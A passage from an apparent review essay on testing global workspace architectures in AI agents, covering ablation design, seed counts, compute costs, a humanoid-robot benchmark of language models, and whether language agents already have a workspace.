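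He and Wu conclude that an architecture determines what information each module can receive, while training determines how the modules use it. They recommend that claims about workspaces, whether designed or discovered, rest on tests of message content. Their results also distinguish using messages from selecting them. A version that mixed the messages with fixed equal weights answered 2,001 two-module questions correctly, almost as many as the 2,006 with learned competition. A version in which modules send messages directly to each other also passed the tests of content and memory search. Passing these tests therefore shows that modules use the messages they receive, but not that a shared hub is better than direct links.

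Nobody has reported running the full protocol on an embodied agent, but it would transfer easily. Suppose a robot has a sound program that identifies the object it hears and a map program that stores where things are in the building. On the first trip, a phone rings in the office and there is a kettle in the kitchen. On the second trip, a kettle whistles in the lounge. The researchers would insert the sound program's message from the second trip into the first. If the robot goes to the office, the message had no effect on its destination. If it goes to the lounge, the message already contained the destination. If it goes to the kitchen, the map program combined "kettle" with its stored locations.

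### What a decisive test requires

The protocol can show that an agent uses its workspace, but a test of functional value must show whether the agent does better than it would with another design. Six requirements for such a test follow from the shortcomings of existing studies.

The control agent should receive the same information as the workspace agent, through whatever connections its design allows. The comparison with the four-slot memory agent most clearly fails this requirement, because that agent's cues travelled only through a component that the other agents didn't have.

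A decisive test needs agents with about the same number of weights and the same practice, and researchers should put equal effort into tuning them. *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* gives its agents the same practice through behaviour cloning. But the workspace agent had extra connections, and the control agent's tuned learning rates were much higher at the three smallest sizes, where it did worst. Phua used one learning rate for every agent, chosen after trying three values on a single seed. That is not clearly fairer, because one rate may suit one design better.

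The comparison should also include failed runs. Phua planned to exclude seeds that copied fewer than 95 per cent of the expert's actions. A design that often fails to train is worse for a robot builder than one that always succeeds, and this difference is lost if only the remaining seeds are averaged.

**One part removed at a time.** The projective explorer changed its geometry and its sensor together, and the sound-finding control lost attention and broadcast together. For an agent with several specialists, the minimum set of comparisons would look like this, with each version trained from scratch:

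| Version | What changes | What the comparison with the full agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full workspace | Nothing | |
| No broadcast | The store feeds only the component that chooses actions | Broadcast |
| Wide store | The store can hold everything the specialists produce | Bottleneck |
| Equal mixing | Fixed weights replace competition | Selection |
| Direct links | Specialists message each other without a shared store | The hub |
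| Ordinary memory | A recurrent network of equal size replaces the workspace | The whole design |

A decisive test requires a task that needs coordination. The sound-finding agent had two senses and one sound to follow, and a memory of 32 numbers was enough. Shanahan's robot had to look only one step ahead. A better task would require several specialists to combine what they know, in an order that changes from trip to trip. The need to coordinate should come from the task, not from a designer hiding half the facts from each module. The model whose single reader saw every record answered all 8,192 of its test questions without a broadcast.

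GW-Dreamer's 20,000 steps exclude the data used to train its workspace beforehand. A fair account would add that data to the total and also report the number of weights, the time per decision and the computing time for tuning. Time per decision matters especially for robots, because a workspace that handles one item per cycle could make better choices but too slowly to be useful. Shanahan's robot took 17 seconds to choose between two turns.

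**A decisive test requires stating in advance what result would count against the workspace.** Rudrauf and colleagues set their robots' preferences separately for each situation, with the expected behaviour in mind. When the lead of the sound-finding agent disappeared at large sizes, its designers suggested a richer task, which is a sensible next step but does not count the lost lead against the theory. A stricter plan would state beforehand that the workspace has failed if, for example, it leads the direct-link version by less than five percentage points at the smallest memory size. The text study by He and Wu is a good model. They fixed the test questions, the place to intervene and the measures before evaluating their main models, and they counted every question, including those the models got wrong.

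A threshold like that also determines how many seeds the researchers need. With a standard deviation of s between seeds, roughly

seeds per agent = 16 × s² / (smallest lead worth detecting)²

gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real lead of that size. In the invented warehouse example, s was about 6 trips out of 100, so detecting a lead of five trips would take about 23 seeds per agent. With five seeds, the usual number in these studies, only leads of about 11 trips would show up as reliably.

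Six versions with 23 seeds each require 138 training runs. In the sound-finding study, one run took about five days on a single graphics processor, so the whole comparison would need about 690 processor-days, or 16,600 hours, at one memory size. That is roughly twice what the study used for its final runs. It is a lot of computing for a university group but little for a company that trains large models.

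### The standard set by general-purpose models

If an agent with a workspace beat a matched control agent, that would show that the workspace helps, but not that it is worth building, because general-purpose models can now control robots without a purpose-built design. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured how well they do this in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It connected leading language models to a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models controlled the robot by writing and running code.

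The ten household and industrial tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, moving a box to a shelf and watering plants. A model first practised each task for five episodes and could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes, with a different room, lighting and layout, and started each one from a copy of those files.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra's lead is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between Fable and Sol is too small to mean anything. Astra was perfect on the piano, the abacus and a task in which it fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry to stay in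 the washing machine.

These scores are not directly comparable with those of the workspace agents. The sound-finding agent chose among four actions, while a humanoid has to coordinate two hands and keep its balance. The language models also had an enormous amount of earlier training, whereas the gridworld agents started with none. The benchmark ranks complete systems without removing components, so it cannot show why one model does better than another.

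A general-purpose model can walk a humanoid through an unfamiliar room after five practice episodes, so a robot builder would need to see more than a workspace agent crossing an 8 × 8 grid, which is evidence only about a mechanism. Performance on the dishwasher and laundry tasks still has plenty of room for improvement. Researchers could add a workspace to a system that already does well on the other tasks and measure whether it helps on these two, using the same model, practice and computing time with and without the workspace.

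### Whether language agents already have a workspace

That comparison assumes that current systems have no workspace, which is disputed. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with components for memory, planning and action, as in the humanoid test. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that existing language agents nearly meet the functional conditions of global workspace theory, and that simple changes to their architecture would make them meet those conditions fully. Their further conclusion about experience depends on the theory being true. They also think that language agents are better candidates than earlier workspace systems, including Shanahan's robot, because those systems were very simple and nobody could extend their abilities without redesigning them.

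The paper on the sound-finding agent is less generous to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It accepts that the transformer's attention mechanism combines information from many places, somewhat as a limited workspace does. But a transformer is not recurrent, and the paper finds no distinct workspace in it that gathers information from other components and makes it available to them.

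Both views can be right, because one is about a whole agent and the other is about the network inside it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction. It rates the workspace property as "debated" for a language model alone and as closer to being met in an agent whose shared memory feeds its perception, planning and action components. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) divides the question into six markers: global availability, parallel functions, coordinated selection, limited capacity, persistence with controlled updating, and arbitration that depends on goals. It treats the workspace as a control structure and takes no position on whether having one would make a system conscious.

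For controlling behaviour, the function of the shared memory matters more than whether it is called a workspace. He and Wu point out that in language agents built around a workspace, the workspace is text passed from one model call to the next, so a designer has fixed the channel in advance. Their single-reader model is a reason for caution. If the same language model reads all the text at every step, it may not need a broadcast, because no other module holds anything it needs.

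Researchers could test part of this using the files that the humanoid's models wrote during practice. They could delete the files before the test scenes and count how many episodes each model loses, or swap in files from another task to see whether the content matters. Both tests would measure the value of memory. To measure the value of a workspace, researchers would need an agent whose perception, planning and action components each hold information that the others lack. They could run it once with a shared memory and once with direct messages between components, giving both versions the same total amount of text to read.
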